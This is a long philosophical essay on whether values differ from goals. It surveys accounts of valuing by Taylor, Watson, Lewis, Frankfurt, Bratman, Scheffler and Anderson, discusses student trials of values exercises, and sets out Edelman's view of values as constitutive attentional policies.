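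Anyone who accepts world peace as a value must therefore accept that some values, in the broad sense, are goals. At best, the three differences separate goals from only one kind of value, which consists in a way of acting. The campaigner may also have a value of this kind, such as hearing out people she despises.

A goal that organises someone's whole life is harder to classify. Setiya discusses John Stuart Mill, whose father raised him to be "a reformer of the world". At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened immediately, and realised that he would not. Setiya thinks Mill had treated reform as a task to complete, so he was working towards a point at which his work would no longer have a purpose.

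Until then, though, Mill's goal had done most of what people expect a value to do. It had lasted for years, and he had identified his own happiness with it. It could also guide him when he had no plan. A reformer at a dinner party does not know what the other guests will say, but he will notice an opening to talk about Parliament. Footballers improvise for ninety minutes with the goal of scoring. People also make plans for the sake of their values, as when a generous host writes a shopping list. The third difference is therefore the weakest of the three. Goals and values can both guide improvisation, but they set different standards for it. A remark at dinner serves the goal of reform only if it brings reform nearer, but it meets the standard of honesty just by being honest.

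People also use "life goal" for things like being a good father. That has no end point, and nobody else can do it for a father, so it is a value about how to act, despite the name. Importance does not determine whether something is a value or a goal. *Psychometric properties of the Valuing Questionnaire in a Spaniard sample* places values at the top of a hierarchy of reinforcers that also includes goals, which would make the difference one of rank. But wanting to keep a chat light is a value even though it is minor, because it concerns how one acts. Mill's reforms were outcomes, and therefore goals, even though they mattered most in his life.

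### "My goal is to be honest"

A critic could say that all values are goals, including the ones about manner, since people say things like "my goal is to be honest". Edelman concedes this and replies that he keeps "goal" for outcomes, whereas valuing honesty with a friend means noticing openings for it and taking them. So far, this only establishes how he will use the word. The critic can describe the value as an outcome too, namely that I am honest with my friend whenever an opening comes up. The helicopter test doesn't answer the critic, because the outcome now includes the manner, and a helicopter can't make it true that the skier skied down.

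I think the critic's redescription is possible but expensive.

Someone with a goal normally has a reason to do whatever brings about more of it. If the employee's goal were to perform brave acts, she would have a reason to look for danger. Aristotle, in a passage Setiya quotes, says that a man who made enemies of his friends in order to bring about battles would seem "absolutely murderous". Likewise, a person who values honesty has no reason to start quarrels to create more occasions for honesty, or to tell one lie today because it will lead to two frank conversations tomorrow.

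The critic can avoid these results by making the goal conditional, so that it requires honesty only when an occasion for it arises. But a hermit who never speaks to anyone fully achieves that goal, and he does not have what an honest friend wants. The critic needs a goal that gives people some reason to have friends they can be honest with, but no reason to create occasions for honesty. "Goal" would then mean anything a person tries to live up to, and we would need a new word for the 55,000.

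Treating a value as a goal can also get in the way of living by it, because people with goals tend to check their progress. A cyclist who keeps checking whether he is attending to the wind is attending to his own performance, and someone monitoring her honesty with a friend may stop listening to the friend. The therapy itself has this problem. ACBS's book summary supports working on values but raises the concern that the homework looks very much like monitoring progress towards a goal, which the same pages warn against.

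The critic is partly right, because people do try to live by their values and can fail. A theory that treated values as mere descriptions of someone's style could not account for this.

### Goals as expressions of values

The opposite reduction explains goals by values: people pursue goals because they value aiming high or being diligent, or because they think working towards a particular outcome is part of a good life. Edelman finds this view attractive and suggests checking it in a given case by asking whether the person cares more about having something to pursue than about reaching this goal, and whether they would give up the pursuit if another way of living seemed better. Someone who founds a company, sells it and immediately founds another may well care more about being enterprising than about either company.

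Setiya partly agrees. He advises a scientist tired of solving one problem after another to solve problems for the sake of being at work, instead of working only to solve them. He is even tempted, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", to say that in an ideal life people could treat telic activities purely as means. But he also holds that finishing something can matter for its own sake.

This reduction ignores the importance of the outcome. The parents of a seriously ill child want the child to recover. If the child dies, their devotion has not given them part of what they wanted. Their devotion makes sense because the recovery matters. Similarly, if the employee needs money for rent, she would be glad to get the 55,000 even through a clerical error.

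It is also too easy to find a value behind any goal. Someone could say that a burglar who wants the silver is really living by a value of nerve, but this explains nothing unless they can also say what he would do differently if he only wanted the silver. Edelman's questions are useful because the answer to them could be "no".

Both reductions may look plausible because people rarely have values without goals. As Setiya points out, we have to do something when we spend time with friends, and to do philosophy we have to read a book or work through a problem. Therapists make use of this connection. In *A Web-Based Intervention Based on Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Family Caregivers*, Atefi, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people who were looking after relatives with dementia and had each set one specific, measurable, time-limited goal based on their values. A carer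 who wants to be a patient daughter may need to arrange a free afternoon a week, but she can achieve that goal without being patient.

### Teaching students the difference

If values do differ from goals, learning about the difference might help people. In *Values are not just goals* (2013), Chase, Houmanfar and colleagues tested this on psychology students in their second year or beyond. They randomly assigned the students to online training in goal setting, to the same kind of training plus an ACT exercise on personal values, or to a waiting list. They also used anonymous university records to compare these students with psychology majors who had not responded to the invitation. This fourth group was not randomised, so its members may have differed from the volunteers in motivation.

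Over the next semester, the combined training significantly improved students' grade point averages. Goal-setting alone had no effect compared with either the waiting list or the students who had not responded. The waiting-list students received the combined training after that semester.

This is a good result for the values exercise, but no group did the exercise without the goal-setting, so the trial can't show whether thinking about values helps by itself or only when students also set goals. Some of the benefit may also have come from the extra time the combined group spent thinking about their studies. Chase and colleagues say further research is needed to find out why the exercise helped. Steven Hayes, a co-author, helped to develop the therapy.

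A later trial at Drexel University went less well. In a master's thesis, *The relative effects of goal-setting, values plus goal-setting, and information provision*, Kaye (2016) randomly assigned 168 first-year students to one of three single-session online programmes at the start of their first quarter. One covered goal-setting, another covered values and goal-setting, and the third gave information about university resources, the usual way of helping new students settle in.

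By the end of the quarter, students in both goal-setting groups were less well adjusted to college and had more psychological symptoms than at the start. Students who received the information did not change on either measure. The groups did not differ in quality of life or in how many students stayed at the university. Almost half of the students in the values group withdrew from the programme, and their comments suggested many found it less appealing than the information.

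The values exercise can't fully explain the decline, because the students who only set goals got worse too. Kaye suggests that new students normally deteriorate during their first term and that practical information protected those who received it. That may be right, but the trial had no untreated group to show what normally happens. The values group's results are also hard to interpret because the students who withdrew may have differed from those who stayed. Kaye's trial does not directly contradict the earlier one, because its students were younger and Kaye measured how well they had settled in, not their grades.

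In *Lessons Learned in Digital Health Promotion*, Criddle, Malvini and colleagues (2025) tried a similar exercise on health. They randomly assigned 107 students to hear a recording of about four minutes that either discussed values or gave health advice. The values recording explained that values are directions and goals are what we want to achieve along the way. Students who heard it then wrote down their reasons for looking after their health and received their own words by text message every morning for ten days, while the other group received health tips. The values group's health habits did not improve significantly more than the other group's.

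These trials are evidence about whether the distinction is useful to students, particularly when they learn it online in a short time, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it is true. An exercise on values might raise grades even if values were only long-term goals, because it could remind students why they enrolled. And if values really are different in kind, students might still find the lesson dull and leave. Similarly, a physics teacher whose class gained nothing from a lesson on mass and weight would have reason to change the lesson, but not to conclude that mass and weight are the same.

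The trials are indirect even as tests of whether the distinction is useful. Each compared students who did a values exercise with students who did not, so any benefit could have come from the exercise and not from the idea that values differ from goals. A more direct trial would give two groups the same exercise but tell one that values are directions they can always keep travelling in, and the other that values are long-term goals.

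## What valuing adds to wanting

World peace is a goal, but it would be odd to deny that it is also one of a lifelong peace campaigner's values. People who contrast values with goals may mean to contrast what someone values with what they merely want. Someone halfway through a thriller wants to know who did it, but need not value knowing. If goals were only things people wanted, an account of valuing would be enough to distinguish values from goals. Philosophers have written several such accounts, though many of them were mainly trying to explain free will or practical reasoning.

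Four cases help to compare valuing with wanting. A heroin addict hates his craving, fights it every day and loses. A woman thinks chess is one of the finest games ever invented but has no wish to play or follow it. Rafael, the football fan in Kubala's example, cares a great deal who wins but thinks the sport is worthless. A historian has spent eleven years on a book about the herring trade and wants above all to finish it. Does the addict value heroin, the woman chess, Rafael football, and the historian finishing the book?

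### Judging a desire as well as having it

Charles Taylor's essay *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which appears in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), describes two ways people assess their own desires. A hungry man may put off lunch so that he can both swim and eat. Taylor calls him a simple weigher, because he compares his desires only to work out how to satisfy as many as he can. A strong evaluator also judges desires as higher or lower, noble or base, or courageous or cowardly.

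Taylor distinguishes strong evaluators from simple weighers in two ways. A weigher considers a thing good if he wants it, whereas a strong evaluator can want something and judge it bad. They also give things up for different reasons. A weigher who skips lunch to swim does so only because of the timetable, and he could do both if the canteen stayed open later. No change of timetable could resolve the conflict of a soldier who is tempted to run away, because standing firm is part of being brave. Understanding courage also requires understanding cowardice, whereas a person can know the pleasure of eating without ever having swum.

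A person can often describe the same problem in either way. Taylor imagines someone who overeats and feels that his appetites are degrading him. A friend argues that the real issues are his cholesterol and whether he can still climb the stairs. If he accepts this, he becomes a weigher on this question. The friend may add that his talk of degradation expressed only a leftover childhood fear of losing his parents' love. Taylor replies that hard-headed people of this sort may admire the clear-sighted, calculating life as a higher one, which would make them strong evaluators who don't admit it. That would make them inconsistent, but it wouldn't show that the overeater was right about his dignity, and Taylor doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

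Taylor insists that people do not create their strong evaluations by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a young man in occupied France who is torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice made without reasons could settle the conflict, whereas Ruth Chang thinks a more comprehensive value can settle some conflicts between values. Taylor answers Sartre that the young man has a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If he had created them by choosing, he could end his agony by declaring one of them void.

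Gary Watson's own essay in the collection, *Free Agency* (1975), makes judgement central in a different way, by distinguishing a person's valuational system from their motivational system. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with the person's factual beliefs, yields judgements about the best thing to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move the person to act. The two overlap a good deal, since we would doubt that someone held a value that never moved them. But a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson holds that these people place no value on the act, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh.

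On Watson's criterion, a person's values are the principles and ends that they put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment must be cool because a strong desire can distort judgement while it lasts. Our addict may sincerely say at midnight that one more dose is worth it, though he thought otherwise at noon and will again tomorrow. Watson also excludes attitudes that a person has only absorbed from their upbringing. A man may feel guilty at the thought of divorce while seeing no reason to stay married.

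Distinguishing valuing from desiring doesn't require people to look down on their appetites. As Watson points out, we value eating partly because we get hungry, and most of us would feel we had lost something if tasteless capsules eliminated both hunger and meals. The difference lies in why a person wants something, and two people may want the same dinner for different reasons.

Watson's criterion gives the expected answer about the addict, who would not include heroin in his picture of a good life. It works less well for the woman who admires chess. *Free Agency* equates valuing a thing with thinking it good, and says that thinking it good also means desiring it. She would therefore value chess and have at least some desire for it, which contradicts the case as described. Kubala notes that Watson later called this a mistake, because judging something good is not always connected with motivation.

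### Wanting to want

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, proposes that a value is, roughly, whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition would be circular if valuing something meant believing it to be a value, because a value would then be whatever we would believe to be a value. Lewis therefore leaves judgement out of his account of valuing and defines valuing something as desiring to desire it.

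The addict desires heroin but does not desire to desire it, so on this account he does not value it. The admirer of chess does not value chess either, unless she sometimes wishes she were keener on it. If she does, she values chess even though she never plays. This result is strange if the wish is idle, but less strange if she feels she is missing something.

An older example poses a bigger problem for the formula. In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving was like. He wants to crave the drug for a while, and he may make sure he can't take any. He desires to desire the drug, but nobody would say he values it. A defender of Lewis can reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to treating his patients, and that valuing requires wanting a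 desire for its own sake.

Frankfurt instead distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting it to move you to act. He called the latter a second-order volition. The unwilling addict has one, since he wants to act on his desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same physical condition and may have the same conflicting desires, but does not care which one he acts on. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own made him take it.

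Watson objects that a second-order desire is still just a desire. Adding one to a conflict doesn't explain why it, rather than any of the competing desires, should represent the person. Someone could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires won, just as one of Frankfurt's addicts is indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins. Frankfurt had anticipated this and said that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson replies that the commitment would then explain why the desire represents the person, and the ranking of desires would add nothing to the explanation. He adds that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to win. The objection applies to Lewis as well, but wanting to want something could still be good evidence of valuing it, even if valuing consists in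 something else.

Frankfurt later put more weight on caring. He complained that the ordinary notion of wanting is "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Reasons of Love*). The lectures in Frankfurt (2005), *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, give the example of someone who wants to flick a crumb off the table. They have no objection to wanting this, but they wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. To care about something is to want it and to want to go on wanting it, "at least until the goal has been reached". Someone who cares about something feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and tends to try to revive it if it fades.

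This partially answers Watson, because caring about something involves looking after one's desires over months or years, which is more than having another desire that competes with the rest. Caring also doesn't depend on a judgement of merit. Frankfurt says that children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that parents do not usually love their children because they have noticed that the children are exceptionally valuable. People also recognise the value of many things that they reasonably take no interest in, because those things do not fit into their lives. So the admirer of chess does not care about chess, but Rafael does care about football if he would be sorry to lose his interest in it.

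Frankfurt goes further and argues that things are important to a person only because of what that person cares about. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, not a trivial one. But deciding whether the difference is important takes another judgement of importance, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks that only facts about what people care about can stop the regress. An opponent could stop it earlier by saying that relieving a child's pain is an important difference whether or not anyone cares about it. The argument shows that judgements of importance cannot all rest on other such judgements, but it does not show where they have to start.

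### Policies about reasons

Frankfurt also imagines a father who has a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt says the desire gives the father no reason at all to do it, while some philosophers would say it gives him a weak reason that his other reasons easily outweigh. In Frankfurt's view, the desire gives him "a problem," namely whether to accept the desire or disown it.

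Michael Bratman's account of valuing describes how a person might settle such problems in general. Bratman begins with policies, which are intentions about a kind of occasion and not about a single one, such as always buckling a seat belt. Some policies concern deliberation itself. On this account, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding what to do, so long as the policy does not clash with the person's other policies of this kind. (He has also written about policies that a group shares.)

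A review of Bratman's essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes an example about revenge. A man who wants revenge may have a policy of giving it no weight. The policy stops him from reasoning that he should send a certain letter because he wants revenge and the letter would get it. It also stops him from reasoning that revenge itself justifies the letter, without appealing to his desire. He may go on wanting revenge for years without valuing it.

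Policies can settle choices that judgements of value often leave open. A student may think a life in medicine and a life in music equally good and still have to decide which of them will count when she plans her week. She can settle this by adopting a policy, and she can revise it later without having been wrong about either life. Love, as Frankfurt describes it, is different, since nobody can start or stop loving by deciding to. Bratman concludes that evaluative judgements are not part of what makes up a person's standpoint. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Aligning with the Good*, argues that the points Bratman takes from the philosophy of action do not support this conclusion. The student's case suggests why one might doubt Bratman's conclusion, since her judgement that both lives are good left her to choose between them but also ruled out many other lives.

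Millgram raises a different doubt, about how coherent people's policies are. He considers Bratman's account the best presentation of the debate's central ideas, but thinks those ideas fail because human agency is segmented rather than unified. If he is right, someone might give a project great weight for ten years and none afterwards without being any less of a person.

A person can also have a policy without feeling anything about its object. Suppose a widower promised his wife that he would look after her roses. He gives them weight whenever he plans a holiday and is content to do so, but he feels nothing about them. Bratman could say that he values keeping his promise, and values the roses only because of it. But if he also feels nothing about the promise, it is hard to say that he values either, although he deliberates exactly as someone who valued them would.

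### Emotions and kinds of regard

Scheffler's account combines belief, emotion and perceived reasons, so it would exclude the widower. Scheffler (2024) says that valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and "normally" includes the other elements as well. The emotions vary with circumstances. Because the historian values one book, she can be hopeful when an archive opens, dismayed when a flood closes it, and jealous of a rival with a contract. In the 3:AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, Scheffler says that his account concerns only what it is for someone to value something, and that he has not tried to say what value is.

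Because Scheffler qualifies the emotional condition with "normally", a depressed gardener who feels nothing this winter when frost kills her seedlings may still value her garden. He doesn't qualify the belief in the same way, so Kubala's objection about Rafael stands.

Emotion may also explain how people can still value what they can no longer do anything about. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) asks why it isn't disloyal to let grief subside. We grieve because someone we love has died, and we usually think it appropriate for grief to subside even though the person is still dead. Whatever the answer, a widow who lets her longing fade may still value her husband. Frankfurt's criterion has difficulty with her case because she is not trying to sustain the desire.

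Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), denies that valuing is a single attitude. Loving, respecting, admiring and using are different ways of valuing things. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes Anderson's view that each is "governed by distinct standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire, and conduct". If I respect a stranger, I should not read her letters, but I needn't be overjoyed when she gets a promotion, whereas if I love my sister, I should be pleased for her. To use a thing is to treat it as a means to one's own purposes, as a plumber does with a spanner. A man who valued his friend this way would be mistaken about the kind of regard that friends call for, and valuing the friend more in the same way would not correct the mistake.

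The standards also require a person's responses to fit together. Piper's example is parents who are proud when their children do well but indifferent when the children are in danger. However strong their pride, these parents do not love their children. Anderson says that a person who values something must also express this in the world by setting up the relationship that the attitude implies. Piper agrees that someone who never tries to do this probably doesn't feel what they claim to feel, but objects to making expression a necessary condition. The objection seems right, since a prisoner may love a daughter he cannot reach.

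### Where the verdicts differ

The entries below apply these philosophers' criteria to the four cases. Several extend a criterion to a kind of case its author never discussed.

| | Addict: heroin | Admirer: chess | Rafael: football | Historian: finishing the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | No | Only if she ranks a life with chess as higher | No | Yes, if she would think it unworthy to give up |
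| Watson (1975) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lewis | No | Only if she wishes she wanted it | Yes, if he wants to want it | Yes, if she wants to want it |
| Frankfurt (caring) | No | No | Yes, if he wants to go on wanting it | Yes |
| Bratman | No | No | Yes, if he has a policy of giving it weight | Yes |
| Scheffler | No | No | No | Yes, if she believes it worthwhile |
| Anderson | At most as something to use | Only if she shows admiration for it | Doubtful, since he denies that it matters | Yes, probably out of regard for its subject |

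The case of the addict shows that valuing something is different from wanting it strongly or acting on that want, but it is a poor test because everyone agrees about it.

The example of the chess admirer supports the same point as that of the Icelandic sagas, and Watson's retraction suggests that the point is hard to resist. Rafael's case is more disputed. Someone who thinks that valuing requires a favourable judgement could say that football has personal value for him, just as a tattered doll matters only to the person who grew up with it. Kubala replies that the doll's owner has a unique history with it, while anyone could follow football just as Rafael does. But a pastime can be worthwhile for one person without being unique to them, and Rafael may believe that football is worthwhile for him while denying that it has any worth in general. If he denies that it is worthwhile even for him,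 and still feels that his disappointment was fitting, Frankfurt and Bratman describe him better than Scheffler does.

These philosophers disagree partly because they had different aims. Watson and the early Frankfurt wanted to know when an action is a person's own. Lewis needed an attitude he could use to define value, and Scheffler wanted to describe valuing itself. An attitude might make an action a person's own without involving any particular feeling, as long as it guides what the person does. But it is hard to describe how people value their friends without mentioning what upsets them.

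### Valued goals

All seven accounts allow that, under suitable conditions, the historian values finishing her book. Finishing it is also a goal, because it is an outcome she can fail to reach, as she would if she died with two chapters unwritten.

Philosophical accounts of valuing often include goals among the things people value. Watson lists long-term aims among a person's values, and Frankfurt's definition of caring mentions reaching a goal. Sartre's young man, whom Taylor takes as a model of someone under serious moral claims, wants to help free his country. The unwilling addict, the stock example of someone who values one thing and does another, values staying off heroin, which is also a goal.

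Applying the helicopter test from the ski slope to the historian shows that these accounts don't distinguish valuing an outcome from valuing a way of acting. Suppose a gifted colleague took her notes and finished the last chapters overnight, exactly as she would have written them. She might be delighted, because she valued the existence of the finished book, or feel robbed, because she valued writing it or working patiently through the port records. In either case she could judge what she valued worthwhile, want to go on wanting it, give it weight in her decisions and be upset at losing it, and so pass every test for valuing.

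Taylor comes closest to asking about this, because a strong evaluator judges a desire partly by the kind of life and the kind of person it belongs to. But a wish to see one's country free can belong to an admirable life and still be a wish for an outcome. Anderson makes outcomes secondary in another way, because she thinks most states of affairs are worth caring about only because of the people, animals and things involved in them. The historian might want the book finished out of respect for the fishing families whose letters she has read. Her respect would explain why she has the goal, but it wouldn't make the goal a way of acting.

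People can also want to act in a certain way without valuing it. A man may badly want to be sarcastic to his brother at dinner, enjoy it, and think on the way home that it was beneath him. Sarcasm is a way of acting, but it is not one of his values. To cover the employee's courage but exclude both this man's sarcasm and the finished book, a narrower sense of "value" must require that the thing valued be a way of acting, which rules out the book, and that the person value it rather than just want it, which rules out the sarcasm.

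## Sources of meaning as ways of paying attention

Edelman tries to meet both requirements by defining values as ways of paying attention. In his view, a person who values courage makes a practice of looking for certain things in certain situations because they judge this to be part of living well. Before the employee names a figure, for example, she might look for whatever she is most tempted to leave out. The finished book doesn't qualify as a value, and neither does the sarcasm, since the man doesn't think that looking for openings to mock his brother is part of a good life.

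### How options come to mind

Economists usually treat a choice as a selection from a list. Edelman starts earlier, when the person is still putting the list together. His example is a witty remark he makes to colleagues. At t₀, he decides to look for witty things to say and starts trying out phrases in his head. Later, at t₁, he picks the remark over his second-best joke and over saying nothing. Without the decision at t₀, he would have had no jokes to choose between. He thinks that decision reveals more about him than the one at t₁.

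Some psychologists also think research on decisions starts too late. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most experiments give people a set of options, whereas in everyday life nobody asks us to choose between A, B and C. A review of research on memory and food, *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, gives the example of a waitress who asks if you would like a drink. Most people answer without looking at the menu, by picking from the few drinks they remember. The review cites experiments in which making some options easier to recall changed what people chose. This supports Edelman's premise that choices depend on what comes to mind, but a drink may come to mind because of an advertisement rather than anything the person decided to look for.

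Edelman calls such a decision an attentional policy. Like Bratman's policies, it covers a kind of occasion rather than a single one, and the person follows it without weighing costs and benefits each time. For example, a policy of looking for kind words when giving feedback settles what to look for but not what to say. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Footnotes 2* explains that people need policies because they can't calculate everything. Someone who always rings her mother on Sundays doesn't have to decide whether to ring and can think about what to tell her.

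People can't follow every policy that appeals to them. Edelman would like his words at work to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring, and he would also like to be calm, passionate and as graceful as a dancer. Nobody can look for all of that at once. If he is looking for something witty to say, he is probably not looking for something helpful. Adopting a policy therefore means giving up others, which ticking "fairness" on a questionnaire doesn't require. Edelman (2021) observes that in real situations people pass over many policies that sound very good, such as being endlessly compassionate, in favor of others.

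Edelman would check whether someone really has a policy by asking about recent occasions. A person who looks for chances to be vulnerable with friends should remember several, including some they didn't take. They should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable with his father or when giving directions to a stranger.

Edelman applies the same check to Janet, who has taken a job at the fictional Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it was the only way to feed her children, and also that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have come across many. If she had been looking for any job that paid enough, she would have come across a narrower set of options, and Edelman would conclude that her choice reflects a tough situation more than her values. This is hard to accept,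 because many people would say that a mother who takes a miserable job to feed her children is showing exactly what she values.

Behaviour may provide further evidence. Edelman suggests that purchase records could show whether someone shops by price or by quality. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a more formal method. It models people as planning with only some of the details of their surroundings in mind, and uses their actions to infer biases in what they attend to. The researchers tried it in a driving simulator. Such a method might show what a driver tends to notice, but not whether the driver ever adopted the tendency as a policy, or why.

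### Monday and Tuesday

Most attentional policies are not values. A driver watches the road because he doesn't want to crash. An employee is careful with her words at work because her boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. Edelman says both have made an instrumental judgement, meaning they expect the policy to cause or prevent something.

His main example of a different kind of judgement comes from an early draft, Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*. A man is deeply troubled that he hasn't been honest with one of his friends. On Monday he tries to be honest with the friend to relieve that feeling. He then notices benefits he wasn't looking for. He feels more like the person he wants to be, the friendship seems closer and stronger, he finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. By Tuesday he has decided to be honest in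 all his relationships, and he finds it hard to imagine a good life without being honest with his friends.

The man might say and notice the same things on both days, but his reason for being honest has changed. On Monday he judged that honesty would clear the air. By Tuesday he had judged that honesty is part of what makes a friendship good, at least for him, which the later paper calls a constitutive judgement. He could still list the benefits he noticed on Monday, but they are now his evidence for this broader claim rather than what he is trying to get. Edelman says people reach such a judgement by asking whether a friendship is impossible without honesty, whether it is somehow lesser, and whether honesty gives it a wholeness it would otherwise lack.

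Edelman thinks constitutive judgements save effort. Someone who has concluded that friendship and honesty belong together doesn't have to work out in each conversation whether honesty will be useful. He also thinks these judgements are more robust. An instrumental judgement depends on a fairly complete account of the benefits and drawbacks, whereas people reconsider a constitutive one only if they begin to suspect that they got the overall pattern wrong. Edelman doesn't discuss the disadvantage that people may be slow to notice a mistaken judgement. A man who decided at twenty that real friends tease each other, for example, may hurt a lot of people before he questions it.

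Edelman also describes acquiring a value himself. He used to choose colleagues who were brilliant, effective and playful. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about taking part in the same long-term trends, which felt meaningful, and he began to look for that shared excitement first when hiring. His teams now seem more likely to stay together, but he says he would keep hiring this way even if he knew they wouldn't last any longer.

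A constitutive attentional policy is one that someone adopts through a constitutive judgement, and Edelman uses "values" and "sources of meaning" as names for these policies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) changes the definition slightly, so that a value is a set of such policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend, you will look for one that is open and allows for intimacy. Only the concern for intimacy reflects something you want to honour or cherish, so only that concern can belong to a value.

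### The tests

People don't always know which kind of judgement they have made, so Edelman proposes four ways of finding out.

- **Ask for reasons.** The driver has one or two reasons for watching the road, and they all concern staying alive. On Tuesday the honest friend has many unconnected reasons, and he suspects that he has only begun to discover them.
- **Take the benefits out of consideration.** If the employee learned that her speech had no bearing on whether she would be fired, she would be glad to think about something else. The friend would stay honest even if he could magically have the closeness and the help without opening up.
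- **Offer a clone.** The employee would happily let a clone of herself do the careful talking. The friend would want to do the honest talking himself.
- **See whether they check the results.** On Monday the man has one eye on whether the air is clearing. On Tuesday he attends only to being honest.

The clone plays much the same role as the skier's helicopter, except that the person might hand over a way of paying attention rather than a journey.

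Edelman reports that the results "almost always coincide", but he gives no figures. *Footnotes 2* offers a possible explanation. If a thousand attentional policies support each other, some for talking about feelings and others for planning projects, gardening or cooking, then anyone who adopts one will also get more out of those they already have. The benefits will turn up in many places, and the person will feel that there are more to come. Nobody could easily adjust such a policy according to its results, as a driver does when watching the road more closely in heavy rain.

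The footnotes also discuss people who misdescribe their policies, sometimes to themselves. Suppose someone says he takes out the rubbish while monitoring his effect on the world's ecosystems. When asked how, he may admit that he just pictures a landfill. The interviewer can then ask whether he would still picture it if he were sure his environmentalist friends liked him. If he wouldn't, he pictures the landfill in order to be liked.

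### From "diffuse" to "constitutive"

Edelman changed his mind about what separates the two kinds of policy. *Two Things Oft Called Values* considers calling honesty an instrumental value on Monday and an intrinsic one on Tuesday, but rejects this because it is doubtful that the two "can be systematically separated". The draft instead says that Monday's honesty had a focused purpose, while Tuesday's had diffuse benefits that the man wasn't tracking. It calls the latter a "diffusely-beneficial" attentional policy.

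In June 2021 Edelman described the difference in terms of the shape that reasons form. The reasons for speaking carefully at work form a chain: if I am careless, I will say something my boss dislikes, and then I will lose my job. The reasons for being honest with friends form a star, because they point in many directions and don't depend on each other. He called the starlike reasons bountiful (there are more than anyone has listed), redundant (losing one would not change the decision) and untracked. He did not start to distinguish policies by the judgement behind them until the August paper, where he treated scattered benefits as evidence of that judgement.

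The change was an improvement, because a policy can have scattered benefits without being part of anyone's idea of living well. Suppose a sales manager always listens for people's names and writes them down after meetings. This helps her in dozens of unrelated ways. She doesn't keep track of these benefits, and she would continue if any one of them disappeared. By the June criteria, writing down names is one of her values. But she would gladly throw away the notebook if a pair of glasses displayed everyone's name. In the August paper's terms, she has made an instrumental judgement with many benefits. The drawback is that Edelman again relies on a distinction much like the one questioned in the first draft.

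### What the definition leaves out

In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), Edelman distinguishes sources of meaning from two other things people call values: the banners they carry in political fights, such as equality or feminism, and the norms they think everyone should follow. He doesn't disapprove of the banners, because he thinks people need to take sides and that what they find meaningful often underlies the side they take.

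He uses the term "social vision" for a view of how everyone, or some group, ought to live. In the early draft, a man named Andrew believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and tries to set an example. His chain of reasons ends in a better society. After living this way for a while, he notices what honesty does for his mood and relationships, and he begins to be honest for those reasons instead. Honesty was a social vision for him at first and only later became a source of meaning, although he would have called it one of his values throughout.

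The textbook describes a game based on this distinction. Players complete the sentences "Everyone should be more ___" and "I find it meaningful when I'm able to be ___", then read out only the missing words while the others guess which sentence each word came from. The game works because words like "honest" and "creative" fit in both. The same word can name a cause or norm for one person and a source of meaning for another. One woman may try to be inclusive because she wants to change her company, and another because she thinks noticing who hasn't spoken is part of being a good colleague. Only the second woman's inclusiveness is a source of meaning. Inclusiveness with both motives would still count, because Edelman excludes only what people do *merely* to spread a vision or conform to one.

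He does want to keep the phrase "the values of science". A scientist's values might include intellectual humility and a passionate pursuit of the truth, which scientists find meaningful and science needs in order to work. What scientists do merely to get tenure or collect citations is instrumental, so the definition excludes it. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Improvements for Two Things Oft* gives the example of scientists voting on a change that would reduce their citation counts but be very good for curiosity. They care about both, and an ordinary vote would mix the two. The notes give several reasons for counting them separately, including that someone trying to control the vote could manipulate a norm about publishing more easily than people's curiosity.

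But Edelman's method finds the values of science only where individual scientists already hold them, and what a scientist finds meaningful can differ from what science needs. A chemist may think that racing a rival laboratory is part of doing science well, even if the race makes both laboratories careless. Science may also depend on people publishing failed experiments, even if many of them would do so only because a funder insists.

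### Is there a line between means and ends?

Edelman's early doubt about instrumental and intrinsic values resembles an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo thinks it is a confusion to divide goals into instrumental ones and "terminal" ones, which people want for their own sake. He compares goals to genes. No genes are terminal, in the sense that evolution passes them on for their own sake rather than because they help an organism reproduce. Treating the genes for chlorophyll as terminal would still give us some good predictions, because later genes evolved in ways that helped plants to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes came early, and so many others now depend on them that they are hard to replace. Ngo suggests that human values develop similarly. We start with a few, find strategies for achieving them, and gradually become so attached to those strategies that we develop further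 strategies to serve them. We can then say which goals control which others, and which would be easy to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

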